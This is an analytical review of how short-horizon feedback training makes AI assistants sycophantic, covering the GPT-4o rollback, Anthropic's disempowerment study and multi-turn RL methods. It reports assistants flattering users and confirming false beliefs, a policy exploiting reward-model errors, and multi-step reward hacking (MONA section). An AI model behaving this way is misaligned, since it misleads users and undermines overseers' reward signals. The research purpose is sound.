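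For training, Anderson and colleagues propose three signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as an invitation to consider the other person's perspective
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out
- comparisons of whole conversations by their later results, such as less regret

They want providers to use follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation first, and for training only once someone has validated them.

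The paper contains no experiment, so it is unclear whether such a mode would leave people better off. Its evidence against current assistants is also weaker than its tone suggests. It relies on Cheng and colleagues, who measured intentions within the session, and on Luettgau and colleagues, who found neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm compared with a chat about hobbies.

An assistant trained to improve people's lives might lecture them or steer them towards its maker's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues accept that pushback can become coercive, but answer that users choose the role, see the reasons and can switch the mode off. They concede that some paternalism remains because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want the choice of defaults and labels audited. They also liken a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child's demands for sweets. This comparison weakens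 their case, because a parent can overrule a child in a way that a coach can't overrule an adult client, who is free to leave.

Someone also has to define well-being. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with measures specific to the decision at hand, weighted according to the context and the chosen role. They decline to commit to one philosophical doctrine. These measures can conflict. Cheng and colleagues, for example, treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, but a person who ends a draining friendship may score badly on it while becoming more satisfied with life. The user's stated goals could settle some of these conflicts, but the provider would still choose the scales and the starting weights.

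People may reasonably prefer the short-term good. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort rather than self-improvement, and Anderson and colleagues would let them have it, since the coach mode is optional and reversible. This answers the objection but makes the mode somewhat less useful, because a user who chose the coach to avoid being soothed can switch it off when soothing is most tempting.

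Few people may pick the coach. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most of the participants who tried three chatbots chose the sycophantic one. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many of whom preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like persona or an ordinary chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers will mainly have to change the models. Such changes would affect people who never asked for them, which makes the charge of paternalism harder to answer. But the participants chose after three exchanges with each unlabelled chatbot, and people who knew what each mode was for might choose differently.

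Anderson and colleagues also consider the objection that following up with users is noisy and intrusive. They agree that it is difficult, and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the effect.

Other critics would leave training alone and rely on instructions and interface design. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for approval will keep undermining such measures. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both positions. They made a neutral chatbot from GPT-4o without retraining it, but only by adding a second step that deleted the remaining flattery from each reply.

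## Evidence from deployed assistants

Companies that run chatbots collect far more feedback than any trial could, and it comes from people with real problems. But a company often changes several things at once, and only some users rate anything, so the cause of a change in feedback is hard to identify. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the chatbot flattered people too much.

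### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It reports that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

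The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and each of two new signals gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With one new signal at a weight of 0.25, the frank reply wins:

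- frank: 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825
- flattering: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675

With both new signals at that weight, the primary signal's share drops to 0.5. The frank reply then gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so the policy learns to flatter even though the primary signal still scores the frank reply higher by the same margin as before.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this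 the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, specialists had doubts about a model that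 scored well with users.

### How firmly OpenAI blamed short-term feedback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post after the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer post on 2 May, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part". It described no test that removed only the thumbs signal, and without one nobody can say how much that signal contributed.

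The new signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at the time about "the last couple of" updates. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes an older source of pressure toward sycophancy. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o had learned largely from users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Some staff had warned against overusing these signals.

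Users began complaining within days, so OpenAI didn't need months of follow-up to find the fault. The A/B tests may have missed it because people enjoy an occasional compliment but tire of getting one in every conversation. Or most users may have liked the update while a vocal minority hated it, which wouldn't be visible in an average. It's unclear from the published accounts which explanation is correct.

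### What users of Claude rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for *disempowerment*, which it defines as a person having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

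A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment:

- *Reality distortion*: the assistant might lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

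To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each type in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

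These rates are rough. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors can also distort rates this low. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The analysis likely missed some real cases too, since the first filter lost about a tenth of the conversations the researchers wanted to keep.

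The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations.

The pattern could have other explanations. The data include only people who chose to rate a conversation, and those who come for reassurance may rate more generously than those who come to fix a bug. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of subjects can't account for it, but differences between users within a subject still could. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that questioned their suspicions about the neighbours. The randomised trials of sycophantic advice partly fill that gap, because participants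 given replies at random rated the flattering ones higher.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values. The researchers identified many of the latter conversations by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted, so the selection method partly accounts for the low ratings. Still, the contrast resembles the result from the simulated shop, where buyers' ratings fell only once they learned what they had bought.

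### A production-scale reward model on the same problem

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model directly. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a claim or decide what to do. They kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which ones supported disempowerment. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection with a reward model about the size of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

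Choosing from more replies neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much. To see what this means, let p be the share among all replies. If the reward model's choices have nothing to do with disempowerment, the share among the selected replies stays at p however large N is. A selector that always avoided such replies would fail only when all N were disempowering, which happens with probability

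p^N

if the replies are independent. With p = 0.5 and N = 8, that is about 0.4%. Anthropic's reward model behaved much more like the indifferent selector.

On average, the reward model showed little preference for or against disempowering replies. That is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, because a reward model that copied them might have favoured such replies. But a developer who relied on this reward model would get little protection from disempowering replies, and the average could hide a preference for them on some prompts and against them on others.

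The test results don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to provoke bad replies. Opus also graded inconsistently. When two replies gave identical advice, it sometimes passed only one, because that reply added a phrase like "but you know best". Best-of-32 sampling puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than a full training run does. The experiment also included no human ratings of these replies, so it can't show whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the feedback it was trained on.

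### Behaviour that weakens in long conversations

Many of the worst conversations in the Anthropic study were long. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs about surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Most groups of conversations involving reality distortion got worse as they went on, with users building on each confirmation. A rater comparing two replies halfway through might see only a small step from what the assistant had already accepted.

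OpenAI has disclosed a related weakness in ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

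OpenAI didn't say why its models behaved worse in long conversations. Training mostly on short conversations is a plausible cause, but models can also lose track of early messages in a long text or imitate the drift of the conversation so far. The disclosure therefore shows that good behaviour in short exchanges doesn't guarantee good behaviour in long ones, but not that a reward model caused the problem.

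OpenAI later announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company described a new test made up of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it.

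That 95% score depends on what counts as a good reply. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies to people in distress were desirable. They judged a different set of replies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 95% must mean agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines rather than with every expert. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in an outside test that October, GPT-5 handled mental-health problems better than GPT-4o but couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in longer conversations.

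By May 2026, OpenAI was also working on risks that spread over separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. The problem is the same as in the blood-thinner example, but the stakes are higher, since a question that looks ordinary by itself may be alarming from someone who talked about harming a relative the day before.

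OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. For GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the gains across several conversations were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

The company also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. Because the summaries help only in rare conversations, ordinary preference comparisons would have given a reward model almost no signal that the summaries were valuable.

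### Using return visits as a signal

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised that its revised use of feedback would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't describe the measures or their weights. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

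Commercial pressure favours judging an assistant by how many people use it each day. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Makers of companion chatbots have a longer history of openly using return visits. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), researchers at Chai trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or ask for a different reply. They judged the results partly by *retention*, the share of users who still came back, over a thirty-day A/B test. Retention fell more slowly when a reward model chose the replies.

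*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed account that Meta published in March 2026, describes fifteen versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Two smaller models, which predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, helped select training examples. The reinforcement learning improved only the next reply to a fixed conversation, so it had a horizon of zero.

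Even so, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much active users did). A reward model trained on single replies can therefore improve a result that appears only over days, at least when the result is engagement.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

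An immediate signal can also be too weakly linked to retention to stand in for it. In their work on Meta's general chatbot, Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a user's first-day messages that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of the user being active a week or two later. But users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The model that earned 28% more of them raised the rate to about 0.128%, a gain of 0.028 points. Even if hearts *caused* people to stay, that gain would raise the odds of staying by only

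1.08^(0.028/10) − 1 ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02%. The reward model predicted differences in heart rates between ten versions of the chatbot very well, with a correlation of 0.95, so the weak link was between the heart and the later visit.

### Why returning is not the same as being better off

Retention does have an advantage over a thumbs-up, because someone who comes back after a month has had time to learn whether earlier advice worked. If an assistant's code keeps crashing, a programmer will notice and switch to another product. Retention is most trustworthy in cases like this, where people can judge the result and have an alternative.

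Return visits are the least trustworthy measure of quality where the assistant affects how much people need it. Suppose one student gets worked solutions every week and returns with each new problem set. Another gets hints, learns the method and stops asking after a month. A developer who rewards return visits will train the assistant to give solutions, although the second student got more from it. OpenAI similarly wrote in an August 2025 post that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". People also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the assistant has stored details about them that a rival would have to learn again.

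People who use an assistant heavily can still have poor well-being. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that took frequent visits as a sign of well-being would have been wrong about these users.

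The same journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases have no control group, and some of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have had crises anyway. But the cases show that a person can keep using an assistant for hours every day while their life gets worse.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o long after the failed update. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of its users still used GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate of Fortune (2026). Their loyalty might mean that GPT-4o helped them in ways newer models didn't, or that they had come to depend on its approval. Usage would be equally high in either case, so it can't be used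 to tell which explanation is right.

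## Training experiments with rewards that look further ahead

Nobody can isolate the effect of short-sighted feedback in a deployed assistant, because companies change too many things at once. In a training experiment, researchers can vary how much a comparison covers, or how late the reward comes, and hold most other things fixed. If short, local comparisons cause reward models to miss long-term and contextual quality, then comparisons that cover more, or rewards that come later, should help. StoryReward and LongRM fit this prediction, since training on long stories and long documents, respectively, made them better at judging such material. Most of the experiments below test the prediction on conversations.

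### Pairs that differ across several turns

Li and colleagues designed MUSIC to fill the gap they had found in the Skywork data, where the two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. The method builds new pairs without human raters:

1. Take the first few turns of an existing conversation and make two copies.
2. Have a language model continue both copies for up to five turns, playing the user and the assistant.
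3. In the "chosen" copy, the assistant answers each message normally.
4. In the "rejected" copy, the assistant turns each message into a related but different request, answers that request well, and leaves the altered request out of the conversation.

Every rejected reply is therefore fluent but slightly beside the point. If the user asks how to shorten a cover letter, the assistant might explain how to structure one. The simulated user then responds to that reply, so the two conversations diverge.

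Li and colleagues trained two reward models from the language model Gemma-2-9B, one on about 73,000 Skywork pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 31,000 from MUSIC. Each then guided 1,000 three-turn conversations by picking the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn. An LLM judge preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model, and its advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

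Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so the MUSIC-trained model may have learned Gemini's preferences as well as anything about conversations. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments in the test, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning (78.6% to 82.5%). But RewardBench mostly tests single replies, so that gain suggests the model learned something general from the new pairs, such as checking whether a reply answers the question.

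A reader can also spot the flaw in a MUSIC pair by looking at any one turn. To test whether spreading the flaw over several turns matters, the researchers would have needed a third model trained on 31,000 *single-turn* pairs made in the same way, but they report no such control. Both models also trained for the same number of steps, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset more times, which may have hurt its performance.

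### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, dropped turn-by-turn labels altogether. Their judge compares two finished conversations that began in the same way, and training works out which replies deserve the credit. Let Q(x, y) be the probability that a conversation wins such a comparison against another one by the same policy, if the policy gives reply y at point x. (The full definition also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model.) The update is

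π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) × π_old(y | x)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(x, y))

where μ is the original model, η is the step size and α controls how strongly training pulls the policy back towards μ.

In the slow laptop example, suppose the policy is equally likely to send the list of fixes or ask the clarifying question. Conversations with the list win 40% of the time, and those with the question win 60%. With η = 1 and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the question's odds rise by a factor of e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and its probability goes from 50% to 55%. The updated policy then plays against itself. Shani and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the drift penalty. The proof doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula, so it also covers circular preferences.

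The experiment tested the method, MTPO, on simulated lessons. A teacher has to explain a topic without knowing at the start how the student prefers to learn, for example through discussion rather than lectures. Small language models played both parts, and Gemini Ultra compared the lessons. RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies in 54.8% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82.0% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The best version of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF in 71.2% and 86.1% of comparisons, respectively.

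One control suggests that the judge's lack of foresight isn't the whole problem. In the ordinary single-reply condition, the judge had to estimate how each reply would affect the rest of the lesson. In the control, the researchers continued the lesson from both replies and the judge compared the results. The teacher trained on these comparisons won only 48.5% of the time against the ordinary one, while the teacher trained on whole conversations beat each of them about 60% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's value go out of date as the policy changes. Pairs of replies that share the same history also can't be used to compare two quite different routes through a lesson.

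This experiment did not measure learning. The judge's instructions define a good lesson by qualities such as clarity and encouragement, "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". Training on whole conversations produced lessons that Gemini rated higher, but those ratings are still immediate judgments of a longer text.

In a second test, a car dealer negotiates with a customer, and the reward depends on an objective result, the sale price. MTPO, which learned only from a model of which conversation in a pair was better, scored 58.6. Direct training on the price scored 58.4, and RLHF with a learned reward model scored 53.2. In this task, comparing whole conversations was about as useful for training as using the sale price.

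### Replaying a conversation from the same point

A policy trained only on last replies has a further problem. It practises on conversations that some other model began, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address this and the short horizon together with a method called REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a random turn, writes two different replies, y and y′, and plays both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the finished conversations, and training adjusts the policy to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

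(1/η) × [ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π_new(y′)/π_old(y′))] = r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′)

If the conversations score 0.9 and 0.5 and η = 1, the odds of y against y′ should rise by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because the rest of each conversation is partly random. But the average difference over many pairs equals the difference in long-term value between the two replies, so REFUEL needs no separate network to estimate that value.

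Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user and ArmoRM as the reward model. GPT-4 then compared 500 conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained models won at each turn. The first three rows use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
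|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, recorded history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last reply only, policy's own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, recorded history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, policy's own history (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

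Rewarding later results added about 2.5 points, whichever history the policy was trained on. Training the policy on its own history added a similar amount. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from the choice of history rather than the reward's horizon, and a developer who saw a chatbot get worse over a long conversation could easily blame the reward model for a fault in the training histories.

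These are small differences for 500 conversations, where chance alone can move a single figure by about four points. Two other training algorithms showed gains in the same directions, which makes the pattern more credible. The paper's claim that REFUEL outperforms the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations has less support. REFUEL led by 4.2 and 3.2 points at the last two turns and trailed at the other three.

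Gao and colleagues also ran a version with user questions from existing datasets, so the policy's replies could not change the next question. REFUEL still beat the best alternative, 82.8% to 80.2% on one dataset and 79.6% to 73.4% on the other. Some of the benefit must therefore come from replies that the policy can build on later, rather than from steering the user.

### Learning value from recorded conversations

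Real customers can't go back and have the same conversation again, so REFUEL's paired endings are available only in simulation. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose for sales chats, called Iterative PPO, needs just one ending per conversation. After deploying a policy, the developer labels every message it suggested with the rewards that followed:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next turn, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a message gets a label of 1 if the customer agrees to buy in the next reply, 0.81 if that happens two turns later, and 0 if it never happens. A network learns to predict G from the conversation and the message. The developer then uses this prediction as the reward in ordinary single-reply training, deploys the improved policy and repeats the process.

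Jiang and colleagues published the method in November 2025 without test results, though they were already trying it on live traffic. According to their own theory, if the predicted values can be wrong by as much as ε, a message that looks better than another by less than 2ε may be worse. The errors are likely to be largest for messages the policy seldom sends, because few results are recorded for them. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's tone, length and use of emoji to cover more kinds of message, but this makes the values harder to estimate.

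The reward also measures what the business wants, so a customer who buys an unsuitable television counts as a success, as in the simulated shop of the RLHS experiment. A better forecast of sales would make the assistant better at selling such televisions. The same procedure could use refunds or complaints as negative rewards if the business recorded them.

### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply by simulating what follows it. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

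task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and an LLM judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one coding example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words but didn't say how to treat punctuation or common words. One reply gave complete code that settled those details for the user, and the other asked about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher because the simulated user's answers led to correct code.

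Wu and colleagues also compared horizons on document writing, using the same three reward components but looking zero, one, two or three turns ahead. Looking ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than looking zero turns ahead. Of these experiments, this is the cleanest test of the diagnosis because only the horizon changed.

Task success rose only modestly in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over a Llama-3.1-8B model that was only instructed to ask questions. Textual similarity to the target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of programming tests passed from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of mathematics problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity rose far more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the writing task, but the training had explicitly rewarded it.

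Unlike the other methods here, CollabLLM was also tested with real users. In the study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while CollabLLM's rose. Participants gave all these ratings during or right after the session, and nobody else assessed the documents.

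The trained model also asked questions when it shouldn't have. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% before training. But it answered only 72.3% of the *clear* questions directly, down from 90.4%. If both mistakes are equally bad, and p is the share of questions that are ambiguous, training helps only when

(52.8 − 16.3) × p > (90.4 − 72.3) × (1 − p)

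which means p has to be above about 0.33. For an assistant whose users mostly ask clear questions, the longer horizon would have made things worse.

### Dividing a late reward among the turns

When one score arrives at the end of a conversation, every reply gets the same credit, including the useless ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second network to divide it up. The network learns to predict the final outcome from the whole conversation in such a way that its prediction is a sum of contributions from the individual turns. If turn k contributes c_k, it receives

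reward for turn k = R × e^(c_k/η) / Σ_j e^(c_j/η)

where R is the outcome and η now controls how evenly the credit spreads. With R = 0.8, η = 1 and contributions of 2, 1 and 0, the three turns get about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

This raised the overall score by 34% in mathematics tutoring, 12% in document writing and 8% in medical consultations, compared with giving every turn the full outcome. All three tests used simulated users and a 3-billion-parameter policy. But the overall score subtracts points for length, and in tutoring more than half of the improvement came from shorter replies. Tutoring accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 32.5%. Dividing the credit among turns at random also did fairly well, with an accuracy of 30.0%.

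Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the network agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, so it can evidently identify which replies helped. But "tutoring" here means the assistant must extract an incomplete problem from a student and solve it. An assistant that hands over the solution gets full marks, so better credit assignment would not help the student with the exam.

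### Rubrics for long outputs

For a single long response, developers can use a rubric to make the judge consider more of the text, and a language model can write a separate rubric for each prompt. For the forty-page funding proposal, one criterion could be that the staffing plan matches the budget. A judge with that instruction would compare page 5 with page 31, which a general request to pick the better proposal doesn't mention.

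A rubric's weights matter as much as its criteria. If ten criteria are weighted equally, a proposal that contradicts itself but meets every other criterion scores 0.9 and beats a consistent proposal with two minor omissions, which scores 0.8. A judge's rubric scores can also conflict with its overall preference, as GPT-4o's did in Long-form RewardBench.

*LongReward* (2024), an early example of scoring on several criteria, uses AI feedback on four dimensions to build preference pairs for questions about long documents. Compared with supervised training alone, training on those pairs improved performance on long-context tasks by an average of 4.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% for GLM-4-9B. The answers also contained a higher share of supported facts, and human evaluators preferred them more often on all four dimensions. These tests concern long *inputs*, so they don't establish that the method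 keeps a long answer coherent.

Dynalize, a 2026 method that adds penalties as new faults appear during story training, provides more direct evidence. Its final score on a creative-writing benchmark was 60.5, compared with 54.8 for the reward model alone, although the same language model proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark. The penalized faults included repeated confrontations and a character whose name changed partway through, which someone writing a rubric in advance might not have anticipated. For long outputs, updating the criteria during training may therefore matter more than starting with many.

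### When more turns don't help

In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Song and colleagues found no advantage in training over several turns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Single-turn training rewarded a correct answer. In multi-turn training, the model received a standard message after a wrong answer that the answer was incorrect and it should try again, and it still earned a reward for a later correct answer.

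With up to eight turns to find the answer, models trained in either way did about equally well. When they had to answer without feedback, the multi-turn models did worse. One version paid less for late success, with a reward of

1/log₂(t + 1)

for a correct answer on turn t, so the second attempt earned 0.63 and the third 0.5. This narrowed the gap, presumably because the model again had a reason to get the first answer right.

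The test without feedback was meant to allow eight independent attempts. But the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's outputs. With that setting a model normally gives the same answer every time, so the test may have measured only first-attempt accuracy. The experiment also covers only one small model and one dataset. A program checked the answers, so no reward model could have caused or fixed any fault.

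Liu and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing tasks with complete information from tasks with incomplete information. A GSM8K problem contains everything needed to solve it, and learning that the last answer was wrong adds very little. In CollabLLM and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user reveals the mathematics problem gradually, and rewarding the whole conversation helped. Since all of these tasks involve mathematics, the benefit seems to depend on whether an early reply changes what the assistant can know or do later.

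By that criterion, a longer horizon should help with requests whose details only the user knows, with negotiations, and with documents that a user and an assistant develop together. It should make little difference when a question includes all the necessary information and has a checkable answer. Liu and colleagues think most multi-turn reasoning is of this kind, but they didn't test this. A longer horizon should also help with teaching and personal advice, but the simulated teaching tasks above rewarded a pleasant lesson or a solved problem, so they don't measure how much it would help a student learn.

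### The case for keeping training short-sighted

Some AI safety researchers see a longer training horizon as a danger. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns an undeserved reward through a combination of steps that would not earn it separately. For example, a writing assistant might persuade the user to accept a very modest goal, and later get an excellent rating for reaching it. A rater who looks at either reply alone might find nothing wrong.

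MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary multi-step training adds the value of later rewards, γV(x′), to a reply's own value, r(x, y). MONA replaces γV(x′) with the overseer's forecast:

r(x, y) + a(x, y)

Here a(x, y) is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply will help later, made without observing what follows. The policy can learn to ask a clarifying question, but only if the overseer expects the question to be useful. It gets no extra reward for a plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't understand.

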